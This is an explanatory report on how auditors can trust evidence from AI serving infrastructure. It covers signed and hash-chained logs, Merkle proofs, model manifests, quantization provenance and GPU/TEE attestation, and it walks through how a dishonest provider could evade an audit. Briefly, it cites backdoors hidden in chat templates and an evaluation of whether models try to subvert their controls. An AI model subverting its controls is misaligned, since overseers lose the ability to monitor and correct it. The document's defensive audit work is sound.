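# Trustworthy evidence for third-party audits of AI serving infrastructure

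## What the auditor needs to know and how evidence reaches it

A third-party audit of AI serving infrastructure checks the machines and software that a company, called the provider, uses to run its AI models for customers. The auditor is an outside party that receives evidence and reaches a verdict on a stated claim. Many customers are tenants, meaning that their work shares machines with other customers' work. Tenants have a stake in the result, but detailed records of machine activity may expose what they were doing.

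An accountant who doubts a company's cash balance can write to the bank, which keeps its own books. An auditor often has no such independent source for what happens inside a data centre. The provider's hardware takes the measurement, the provider's software records it, and the provider's network carries it out of the building. The auditor therefore has to ask how each record was produced and who could have interfered with it on the way. The evidence channel is the whole path from the point of measurement to the auditor's verdict.

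### The claims under test

The most basic claim is that the provider serves the model it says it serves. A provider could submit one version for safety testing and run another with different weights (the learned numbers that shape a model's behaviour), lower numerical precision or a weaker content filter. To check the claim, the auditor needs an artifact identity, which is a precise name for everything that determines the served model's behaviour, and a way to tie that name to the machine that answered a given request.

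A provider may also claim that its inference machines do no training. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, while training changes the model's weights. The claim matters wherever a law or an agreement limits training, because a provider could use the same machines to serve customers during the day and train an undeclared model at night. Accurate records from 990 machines would not reveal training on ten others.

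The claim that the provider logged every request has the same difficulty, since a single unlogged request makes it false and the log contains no trace of that request.

In billing, by contrast, a provider gains from log entries for work it never did. A check for missing records alone would not catch these, so the auditor has to look for invented records too. A tenant gains when some of its work goes uncounted.

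### An example fleet

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation), and each GPU sends one record a minute. Each record identifies the GPU and the minute and includes a few readings, such as utilization, memory traffic and power draw. These measurements, which machines report about their own operation, are called telemetry. Each GPU sends 1,440 records a day, so the fleet sends 1,440,000. At 500 bytes a record, that is 720 megabytes a day, so data volume is hardly an obstacle.

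Small gaps are easy to overlook in a fleet this size. A provider that hides ten GPUs for a day withholds 14,400 records, or 1% of the total, and crashes and network faults could plausibly cause about as many to go missing. The request log and the billing ledger are separate from these minute-by-minute records, but they follow much the same path and face the same risks.

### From counter to verdict

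The reading for GPU 417 at 14:03 begins in a counter, a value that the hardware or its driver (the software that operates the chip) keeps to record activity. On Nvidia's GPUs, the usual utilization counter gives the share of the sampling period in which at least one program was running on the chip, so a reading of 97% is equally consistent with a busy spell of customer requests and a training run. Whoever controls the driver can also make it return 60% instead. That may be the provider, an intruder with administrator rights or, where a tenant rents a whole machine and installs its own driver, the tenant. Running a decoy workload beside the real one also changes the reading, even if nobody has tampered with the counter or driver.

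A collector, a small program on the host machine, reads the counter and writes the record. A dishonest provider can mislead the auditor most easily at this step. It can set the collector to sample when the readings will favor the provider (selective reporting) or leave ten GPUs off the collector's list (omission). It can also present genuine evidence from one machine as if it came from another (relay), for example by having the collector read the idle GPU 583 and record the result under GPU 417.

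The signer then uses two standard cryptographic tools, a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs the record, in practice by signing its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this record. Telemetry signed this way is called authenticated telemetry. The auditor can tell which key signed it and whether anyone changed it afterwards, but the signature does not show whether the reading was true when the signer received it. An insider who can use the private key, or an intruder who copies it, can sign any record.

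A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. An administrator can still switch the machine off but, if the design holds, cannot read the key inside the TEE or alter the program that uses it. To show a remote auditor that the TEE exists, the hardware produces an attestation, which is a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Attestation shifts part of the auditor's trust from the provider to the manufacturer. It does little to protect against false readings that enter the TEE from outside.

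An intruder on the network can drop or delay a signed record but cannot alter it unnoticed. The intruder can also replay the record, presenting genuine old evidence as if it were current, because the old signature remains valid. A timestamp inside the record stops the simplest replays, but a provider that sets the signer's clock can obtain any timestamp it likes. The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number that the auditor picks, sends as a challenge and never reuses. If the signed reply contains the nonce, the signer must have produced it after the auditor sent the challenge. A nonce does not prevent relay, because a fresh reply can still come from the wrong machine.

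The records then stay in storage, normally the provider's own database, until the auditor asks for them. An insider with access to the database can delete or rewrite rows. Hash chains and Merkle trees link entries through their hashes, so anyone who saved an earlier hash can detect such edits, but these structures can't detect that a record never reached storage.

The verifier is the program that checks signatures, nonces and keys against a list of known GPUs. If the provider supplies that list, the check is circular because the verifier can't detect that a GPU missing from the list has sent no evidence. A fail-open verifier accepts missing or invalid evidence, so anyone who can block the evidence, for example by unplugging a cable, can pass the check, while a fail-closed verifier treats missing or invalid evidence as a failure.

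The channel ends with the auditor deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it unsettled. A provider can distort that decision without altering any records if the contract lets it choose which weeks and buildings the auditor examines.

Who tampers with the evidence matters as much as where they do it. An insider or an intruder usually controls one or two stages of the channel, and their tampering tends to leave mismatched records, such as a row that is missing from the store but still appears in a network log. A tenant can usually distort only the readings for its own work. A dishonest provider controls every stage before the verifier and can make all its false records agree with each other. Signatures and careful custody of keys are good defences against the weaker adversaries. Against a dishonest provider, the auditor needs either hardware that the provider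 cannot tamper with or a second writer, a party outside the provider's control that keeps its own record of the same events.

### What current audit rules ask of the evidence

Hardly anyone audited AI companies in this depth until 2026, so few people had to care about any of this. The most developed scheme for grading such audits is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can support. They cover the whole company, including its governance and staff, but they bear directly on the evidence channel.

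| Level | Main evidence | Can it detect hidden training? | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to the model, some internal information, the company's own statements | No | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, compute allocation records, interviews, over months | No | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models; detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic provenance | Major runs, if the compute accounting is adequate | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
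| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logging across the infrastructure, hardware attestation, destructive testing of hardware samples | Even relatively small runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Cryptographic provenance, meaning cryptographic proof of a record's origin, first appears at AAL-3. Yet Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. One AAL-2 test depends less on the provider's logs. Auditors develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour and use them to confirm that the model they examined is the one in deployment. This test cannot detect undisclosed training runs.

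The two upper levels are closer to a research programme than to a service anyone can buy. Both readiness dates depend on significant investments beginning soon, and the paper describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. Even at AAL-3, auditors have to assume that the monitoring works as intended, so a compromised collector or signer remains a risk that only AAL-4 might remove. The paper estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that either of the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year.

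Illinois has gone furthest in law, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which its governor signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and that the annual audit duty begins on January 1, 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, places this duty on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements, chiefly the developer's published safety framework, so the audit covers a claim about inference machines only where the framework depends on it. The auditor receives "all materials reasonably necessary", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's account of the enacted law includes the same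 rule.

The bill contains no rule on the integrity of logs or other evidence. It does require audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". Those standards already oblige financial auditors to weigh the reliability of whatever the client produces, so a careful auditor could check integrity on that basis. But the bill also lets the developer, to protect trade secrets and security, insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. An auditor who leaves with no copy cannot show next year that a record has changed. Taking away a hash of the record would solve this, because a hash fits on one line and reveals practically nothing about a large log, but the bill's wording would let a developer refuse even that.

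The European Union's AI Act requires logging but not an audit of this kind. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The article sets out what the logs are for, including tracing risky situations, but does not require a signature, hash or other protection against alteration. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 12 among the duties whose timing the Commission proposed to change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that, under the final text, the obligations for high-risk systems under Annex III apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI inside regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. In the act, the "provider" is the developer of the AI system, who may well rent the GPUs from another company and see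 no more of their counters than an auditor can.

The voluntary commitments came faster. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires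 and how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells this kind of assurance, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. Neither her critique nor Business Standard's description mentions any requirement that an auditor be able to detect altered or missing records.

Some companies went beyond the accord and promised to let outsiders work inside. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR and three other organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's assessors get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and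 the engineers responsible, as each evaluation requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

Access of this sort can help an assessor check the evidence channel, though it does not guarantee integrity. An assessor inside the company could read the collector's source code and ask the engineer who wrote it why ten GPUs are missing from the inventory. A signature cannot supply that kind of evidence, which also makes it hard to sustain a deception that needs the cooperation of many employees. How useful the access is depends on whom the assessor may talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded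 the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo Research, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months on whether models try to subvert their controls. ITPro lists flagged behaviours and intervention records among the team's materials, and these presumably come from OpenAI's own monitoring systems.

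## The case for signed logs that name the exact model

Embedded assessors still depend on many records that the company's own systems wrote. An outsider could rely on those records if each one identified exactly what was running and nobody could change the record later without leaving a trace. The case for signed logs is that a provider can do both with ordinary software. It already keeps logs for billing and debugging, the cryptography is decades old, and an auditor can check a day's records from 1,000 GPUs on a laptop. Signed logs are the easiest place to start because hardware attestation needs particular chips and a second writer needs another party's cooperation.

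### What a record has to contain

Each one-minute record in the example fleet is 500 bytes, and the readings take up only a few of them. The remaining fields should let a stranger understand the record years later. They include the version of the record format, the GPU's serial number, the start and end of the minute, the record's position in that GPU's sequence of records, the version of the collector that took the readings and the identity of the model loaded at the time. The record also includes a nonce if the auditor has sent one, and it ends with a hash of the previous record and the signature.

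The request log needs much the same fields for every customer request, but with the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and hashes of the request and the response in place of counter readings. A tenant who disputes a bill can then show the auditor the original request, and the auditor can match it to the log without seeing any other tenant's prompts. The provider should hash a random value along with each prompt, because otherwise anyone could guess a short prompt and test the guess against the log.

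Records for AI agents, models that act through tools such as file systems and web services, need more than this. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) proposes a format with fifteen types of entry, including model calls, tool calls, file changes, human approvals and the software versions in use. The format identifies models, prompts and datasets by a version number and a SHA-256 hash. A name alone would not identify the exact model, because a label such as "assistant-latest" can later point to different weights.

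### Naming the model

Even if a signed log included a hash of the weights file, the provider could still change the model's answers by changing what it loads alongside the weights.

| Component | What it is | What the provider could change if the record omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | The whole model, under the same name |
| Numerical precision | How many bits store each weight, and how the provider rounded them | The tested version, for a coarser one that is cheaper to run |
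| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights loaded on top of the main ones | The model's behaviour, with the main weights untouched |
| Tokenizer | The rules that split text into tokens | What the model receives when a user types a given sentence |
| Chat template | The fixed text that the software wraps around each message | Instructions that the user never sees |
| Inference engine | The program that runs the model, with its version and libraries | How the program computes or filters the output |
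| Configuration | System prompt, sampling settings, content filters, routing rules | The strength of the filter, or which requests go to a smaller model |

Signed logs should record the chat template. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites research on backdoors that attackers placed in the template alone, without changing the weights.

The provider can list a hash for each component in a short file, called a manifest, and use the hash of that manifest as the artifact identity. At 32 bytes a record, this hash accounts for about 46 of the fleet's 720 megabytes a day.

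Changing one character of the system prompt produces a new artifact identity. Providers make such changes often, so an auditor might see a new identity every week or even every day. Because the manifest hashes each component separately, an auditor who sees that only the system prompt's hash has changed can ask for the old and new text without rechecking the other components.

Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are the same, so the auditor has to compute the reference hash from the files it tested, or watch the provider do it. After that, the auditor can check millions of records against one 32-byte value without needing a copy of the weights. Hardware attestation addresses the separate question of whether a machine really loaded the files named in its records.

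### The signed model and the served model

Developers commonly release a model's weights at 16 bits per number. Converting them to 8 or 4 bits, called quantization, saves memory and money but produces a different file, which the developer's signature on the original weights does not cover. Whoever did the conversion can sign the new file, but that signature only identifies the signer and doesn't show that the file came from the original weights.

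Liu and Tsai measured how often an outsider could establish that link independently. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. GGUF is a format for models, usually quantized, that people run on their own computers. Two repositories had no weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. Liu and Tsai asked whether a stranger could repeat each conversion from recorded inputs and get the same file, bit for bit. Their test required four things:

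- the original weights
- the name and version of the conversion program
- any calibration data, meaning statistics from running the model on sample text that show the program which weights matter most
- the build environment, such as the compiler settings and processor type.

None of the 198 passed. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that none could have, because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. They therefore searched the model cards, where publishers describe their files. Nineteen cards named the release of the conversion program, but none named a compiler, a target processor or the floating-point setting that turned out to matter. By a generous count, the original weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148 repositories.

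The reconstruction trial is better evidence of how hard the problem is than a zero that follows from the file format. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all from one publisher whose cards named the release. With only the information on the cards, they reproduced one file. They then supplied two missing details, the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model and whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single operations, which round slightly differently. With both, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most servers, and five matched on ARM processors. The remaining file came from an older release of the conversion program, and none of the six builds they tried reproduced it.

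Publishers also have to supply the calibration data itself. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration data from the same sample text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, but using the recomputed data changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model.

Such differences are harmless in themselves, but they can mask tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that, if a verifier doesn't know the build environment, about two million small random edits among 1.1 billion weights could pass for ordinary rounding. They also made a targeted change that altered the model's answer and that none of their statistical checks detected. No edit can pass an exact hash comparison, because any edit changes the hash.

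When Liu and Tsai told the compiler not to merge operations, two platforms produced identical files in all four formats they compared. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.06%, which they could not distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, the conversion program still did not use this setting by default.

These results may not fully carry over to a commercial provider, because the census covers files that people download and the trial covers conversion on ordinary processors. Liu and Tsai did not test methods that quantize models on GPUs, and they suggest that those may need attestation instead. An auditor of a hosted service can more simply test the quantized file itself and record its hash. The tested file and the served file are then the same, so nobody has to reconstruct anything.

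That option takes much more work if the provider makes a separate conversion for each type of GPU, and it comes too late if the safety tests covered only the original weights. In either case, the manifest should record how the provider made each served file, including the hash of the source weights, the precision of each part, the hash of the calibration data and the build environment. Liu and Tsai found no signing or attestation specification that requires the calibration data, or the environment in a form that a verifier could recreate. Even a perfect reconstruction won't reveal that someone prepared the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantization, because the auditor will reproduce the same misbehaving model.

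### Chaining the records

Suppose the record for GPU 417 at 14:03 names a model that the auditor never approved, and the provider notices a week later. If the provider signed each record separately, it can sign a replacement and delete the original. A hash chain makes this much harder because each record contains the hash of the one before it. To keep the chain consistent after replacing the 14:03 record, the provider has to update the hash in the 14:04 record, then the one in the 14:05 record, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who saved any later hash from the original chain can detect the change.

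In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined the chain with keys that change after every entry. One of their examples was an electronic wallet that an attacker might break into and that occasionally contacts a trusted computer at a bank. The wallet and the bank share a secret starting key. For each entry, the wallet computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the secret key can produce or check. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, the steps for entry *j* are:

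- chain value: Y(j) = hash(Y(j−1), entry j)
- tag: Z(j) = MAC of Y(j) under the key A(j)
- next key: A(j+1) = hash(A(j)), after which the wallet destroys A(j).

Because nobody knows a practical way to reverse a sound hash function, an intruder who takes over at 15:00 gets the current key but cannot work out the one used at 14:03. The intruder can delete earlier entries but cannot forge replacements, a property cryptographers call forward security. The bank can derive every key from the first one, so it will notice the gap when the wallet next makes contact.

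Schneier and Kelsey stated that no such method protects entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it records. In a provider audit, the attacker may be the provider, in control from the first entry. A dishonest provider can keep a copy of the starting key and rebuild the whole chain at any time. Changing the keys therefore protects against thieves and rogue administrators but not against the provider.

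MACs have another drawback, since anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. If the auditor produced a damning record, the provider could claim that the auditor had made it up. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) object to shared-key logs partly because the public cannot verify them. Digital signatures solve this, since checking one takes only the public key. They require more computation, as Yavuz and colleagues point out, but the example fleet produces about 17 records a second, and any modern processor can sign that many.

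Schneier and Kelsey also suggested that machines record each other's chain values in their logs. An intruder would then have to tamper with several machines to hide one change. Cross-linking adds little when one company owns all the machines, but it works much better if one of the logs belongs to someone else.

### Short proofs from a long log

A chain is slow to check because the auditor may have to go through everything between an old record and the latest trusted hash to confirm that record. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach reported that this takes 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, compared with 3 kilobytes in their own design. Their design assumes that nobody trusts the party keeping the log, an assumption that fits a provider audit better than it fits the bank and its wallet.

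The design uses a Merkle tree. The provider hashes every record, then hashes the results together in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. The fleet produces 1,440,000 records a day, so the tree needs 21 rounds of pairing, enough for up to 2,097,152 records. With 20 rounds it would hold only 1,048,576.

To prove that the 14:03 record is in the log, the provider sends the record with an inclusion proof, which is the neighbouring hash from each round. The auditor hashes the record, joins that hash with the first neighbour, hashes the pair and repeats this up to the root. If the result equals the root that the auditor already holds, the log contained exactly this record when the provider computed that root. For the fleet's daily log, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes with SHA-256, which is not much more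 than the record itself.

Proofs this small make spot checks practical. Imagine that the provider hands over the day's root and afterwards deletes the 14,400 records from ten GPUs. The auditor picks 300 positions at random and asks for the record and proof at each. If *m* of *N* records are gone and the auditor asks for *k*, the chance of hitting at least one gap is

1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In this case the chance is about 95%, and the auditor has to download only about 350 kilobytes.

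The same 300 requests would detect a single deleted record about once in 4,800 attempts. An auditor worried about single records should download all 720 megabytes and recompute the root, which takes a laptop seconds. Neither method can detect that the provider left out a record before computing the root.

The auditor also needs to know that the log has only grown since the last visit. A consistency proof establishes this by connecting an old root to a new one. Crosby and Wallach illustrate it with a log that has grown from three records to seven. The auditor holds both roots and receives five hashes: one for records 1 and 2 together, one each for records 3 and 4, one for records 5 and 6 together, and one for record 7. The auditor can rebuild the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both results match, the auditor knows, without reading any records, that the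 first three are unchanged. These proofs stay small as the log grows, and one for the fleet would take up around a kilobyte.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere. The slower rate is about 100 times what the fleet needs.

### Checkpoints outside the provider

All these proofs depend on a root that the provider can no longer change. The provider therefore signs a checkpoint containing the number of records, the root and the time, and sends it to someone outside the company. With a common signature scheme, a checkpoint is about 112 bytes, so one a minute adds up to about 160 kilobytes a day. After sending a checkpoint, the provider cannot alter the records that the checkpoint covers without making a later proof fail. The provider can still rewrite records newer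 than the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints leave a dishonest provider up to an hour to alter a record.

The web already relies on such a scheme. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and an attacker who deceives or breaks into a certificate authority can obtain one for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they did not request. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the current version from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets a log give the submitter a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has seen the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log, and failure to supply one is evidence against the log. An AI provider could issue similar receipts to its tenants.

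### Two auditors, two different logs

A provider can pass every check described so far and still deceive its auditors by keeping two logs. Suppose ten of its GPUs spent the day training an undeclared model. A regulator's auditor is checking the claim that these machines do no training, and a large customer's auditor is checking the customer's bill. The provider shows the regulator's auditor a log in which the ten GPUs were idle, and shows the customer's auditor a log in which they were busy with the customer's requests. Each log has 1,440,000 records and its own properly built tree, so all the inclusion and consistency proofs are valid.

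The deception fails if the auditors compare their midnight checkpoints. Both checkpoints have the same record count and the provider's signature, but their roots differ. A log can have only one root at a given length, so the two checkpoints prove that the provider signed conflicting logs. Anyone with the provider's public key can verify this without seeing any records. Both logs are false in this example, but the comparison alone does not show whether either log is true.

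Auditors who took their checkpoints at different times will have different roots even if the provider is honest. They then ask for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which a provider with conflicting logs cannot produce. Laurie's early draft of the Certificate Transparency standard describes comparing roots and consistency proofs as an efficient way to catch a log that shows different things to different people. The provider also cannot merge its two logs later without being detected, so it has to stop the auditors from comparing checkpoints for as long as they hold their old ones.

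Someone has to compare the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors and clients share them with each other, or that the log's operator publish them where everyone sees the same one. NovaFabric's design uses witnesses, independent parties who jointly sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. A provider would have to deceive or recruit enough witnesses to get a second version of the log accepted. In a commercial audit, the most likely obstacle is a confidentiality clause that forbids auditors from sharing what they receive. The contract should exempt checkpoints, which reveal little beyond the number of records.

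### Logging under heavy load

Signing also takes processor time, and an overloaded logger may start to drop records. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) measured both effects with Nitro, a logger they built for Linux. Nitro records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and tags each one inside the operating system's kernel. It changes the key after every record, as Schneier and Kelsey proposed, and gives each processor core its own key so that the cores don't wait for one another. It also encrypts the tags it periodically stores, because an intruder who could read an old tag could delete all the later records and present that tag as the latest.

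Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on virtual machines with 36 logical processor cores and repeated each test 30 times. QuickLog2, the best earlier logger of this type, used between 15.9% and 895.1% extra processor time. They report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with everyday programs. They chose Nitro's settings from those that kept its average overhead below 32% across the stress tests. Overhead of that size would still be noticeable on a busy server.

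The differences in data loss were even larger. The table shows the share of records lost in three of the seven stress tests. eAudit is a fast logger without tamper protection, and eAudit-SEC adds Nitro's cryptography to it.

| Logger | Tamper protection | Mail server | Intensive reading and writing | Compiling the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.92% | 98.03% | 30.92% |
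| eAudit-SEC | Yes | 35.67% | 52.11% | 9.75% |
| eAudit | No | 1.94% | 4.94% | 0.00% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.37% | 2.17% | 0.00% |

Adding cryptography to an existing logger made it lose far more data, while a logger designed around the cryptography lost very little. A provider that only adds signatures to its current system might therefore end up with a well-protected log that is missing a lot of data.

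Losing even 2.17% of records would be serious for an audit. The example fleet would lose about 31,000 records a day, more than twice as many as ten hidden GPUs would send. But the tests deliberately overloaded the machines, and they measured system calls, which arrive far faster than one record per GPU per minute. A provider could therefore hardly blame overload for gaps in its minute-by-minute records. The request log of a large service is much busier than those records, and Nitro's figures may not apply to it.

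Collecting the records centrally can create its own bottleneck. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric's intake with 314 machines in ten regions. It lost nothing but never accepted more than 61.6 uploads a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. That rate is enough for the fleet's 17 records a second, but the delay would be far too long for a provider that waits for each record to reach safe storage before answering the customer.

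### What cloud companies sign today

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already log individual calls to the AI models they host. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reviewed the documentation for their services as of June 2026 and found that none of them signs or hash-chains those records. The same was true of eleven popular tools for tracing what AI agents do. Seyedkazemi Ardebili did not test the services and is promoting a system that fills this gap, but a company that had such a feature would have good reason to advertise it.

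The closest exception is CloudTrail, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to record calls to its programming interfaces. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, customers can use it to check whether anyone changed or deleted a log file after delivery. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes an hourly digest file that lists the hashes of the delivered log files and includes the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a hash chain. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains that AWS signs the digests with a different private key in each region.

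For an AI company that rents its GPUs from AWS, a CloudTrail log signed by AWS is better evidence than a log the company signs itself, because the company doesn't hold the key and cannot re-sign an altered file. This advantage disappears if AWS is the provider under audit. Either way, CloudTrail's validation covers records of calls to AWS, not the prompts and responses. An auditor could use it to confirm which calls the company's account made, but would still need the company's own manifest to find out which weights, chat template and content filter produced a given answer.

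## The case for hardware attestation

A provider's manifest is only as reliable as the software that writes it. A provider that holds the signing key can sign a record naming the approved model while a GPU runs a different one. Hardware attestation prevents the provider from accessing the key. A program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) generates the key, and the hardware signs a statement that ties the key to a hash of that program. If the provider changes the program so that it names the wrong model, the hash changes, and the auditor can detect the change.

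The auditor can review one program carefully and ignore the rest of the provider's software, because none of it can sign a record. The auditor still has to trust the chip manufacturers and its own reading of the program, but no longer has to trust the provider's administrators continuously.

### Why testing the answers is not enough

An auditor could try to do without hardware attestation by sending questions to the service and comparing the answers with those of the model it tested. Audits at AAL-2 use a test of this kind. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such tests work against a provider that secretly swaps models. It focused on quantized versions, which behave almost the same as the originals.

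Classifiers trained to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions were between about 49% and 52% accurate, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. A statistical comparison of the answers had some success with larger models, but it failed when only one answer in five came from the quantized version. It then flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest one.

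A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Auditors can't require answers identical to a reference copy's, because honest providers would fail. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with random sampling switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, are more sensitive to a model swap. But many providers reveal few or none of them, and they shift with the type of GPU and the software version.

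These results concern subtle substitution. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, so output tests can still catch a crude swap. For subtle substitution, Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the most robust solution, provided companies agree to offer them.

### From the chip to the auditor

A GPU's confidential mode works only together with a confidential virtual machine, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host's administrators cannot read it. The auditor needs evidence about both. Nvidia has published few details of its side, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it by intercepting exchanges between the driver and a single H100 GPU. For the processor, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe Intel's version, called TDX. Put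 together, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The host starts the virtual machine, and Intel's TDX module hashes its initial contents. With the right set-up, this hash covers the operating system's kernel and a small program that checks the disk before anything on it runs, so it indirectly covers the inference software as well.
2. The GPU derives its signing key. Nvidia burns a secret device key into each chip during manufacturing and certifies the matching public key. At start-up the GPU combines the secret with hashes of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which it certifies with the device key.
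3. A verifier program inside the virtual machine collects five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and then checks the signatures.
4. The verifier asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after a key leaked.
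5. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and it identifies the driver and firmware versions.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of expected values for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.
7. The virtual machine requests a report on itself from the TDX module. This covers the hash from the first step and 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill in, for example with a hash of the auditor's nonce, the GPU's evidence and a public key. A separate Intel enclave confirms that the report came from this processor and signs it. Intel calls the result a quote.
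8. The auditor checks the quote against Intel's certificates, looks for its own nonce and compares the virtual machine's hash with the expected one. To get the expected hash, the auditor builds the same virtual machine from source code that it has reviewed.

The verifier in the middle of this sequence runs on the provider's machine, so a "pass" from it counts as evidence only once the quote shows that the virtual machine contained an unmodified verifier. Chantasantitam and colleagues also include the GPU's attestation in their evidence, so the auditor can check it directly against Nvidia's reference values.

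### What the reports leave out

If every check passes, the auditor knows that a genuine Nvidia GPU with known firmware was attached to a genuine Intel processor running a known virtual machine. This assumes that nobody has physically attacked the hardware, a threat that Chantasantitam and colleagues leave out of scope.

Hardware attestation can be better evidence that a machine does no training than a utilization reading, which can be as high when the machine is only answering requests as when it is training. A virtual machine that contains only inference software and cannot load other code cannot train a model, however busy it is.

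But the GPU's report contains nothing about the weights, prompts, answers, utilization or power draw. Neither report shows where the machine is or how many others the provider owns, and a genuine report could come from a different machine. Both reports also describe a particular moment. The provider can later shut down the approved virtual machine and start another on the same GPU, and the earlier reports will still be valid.

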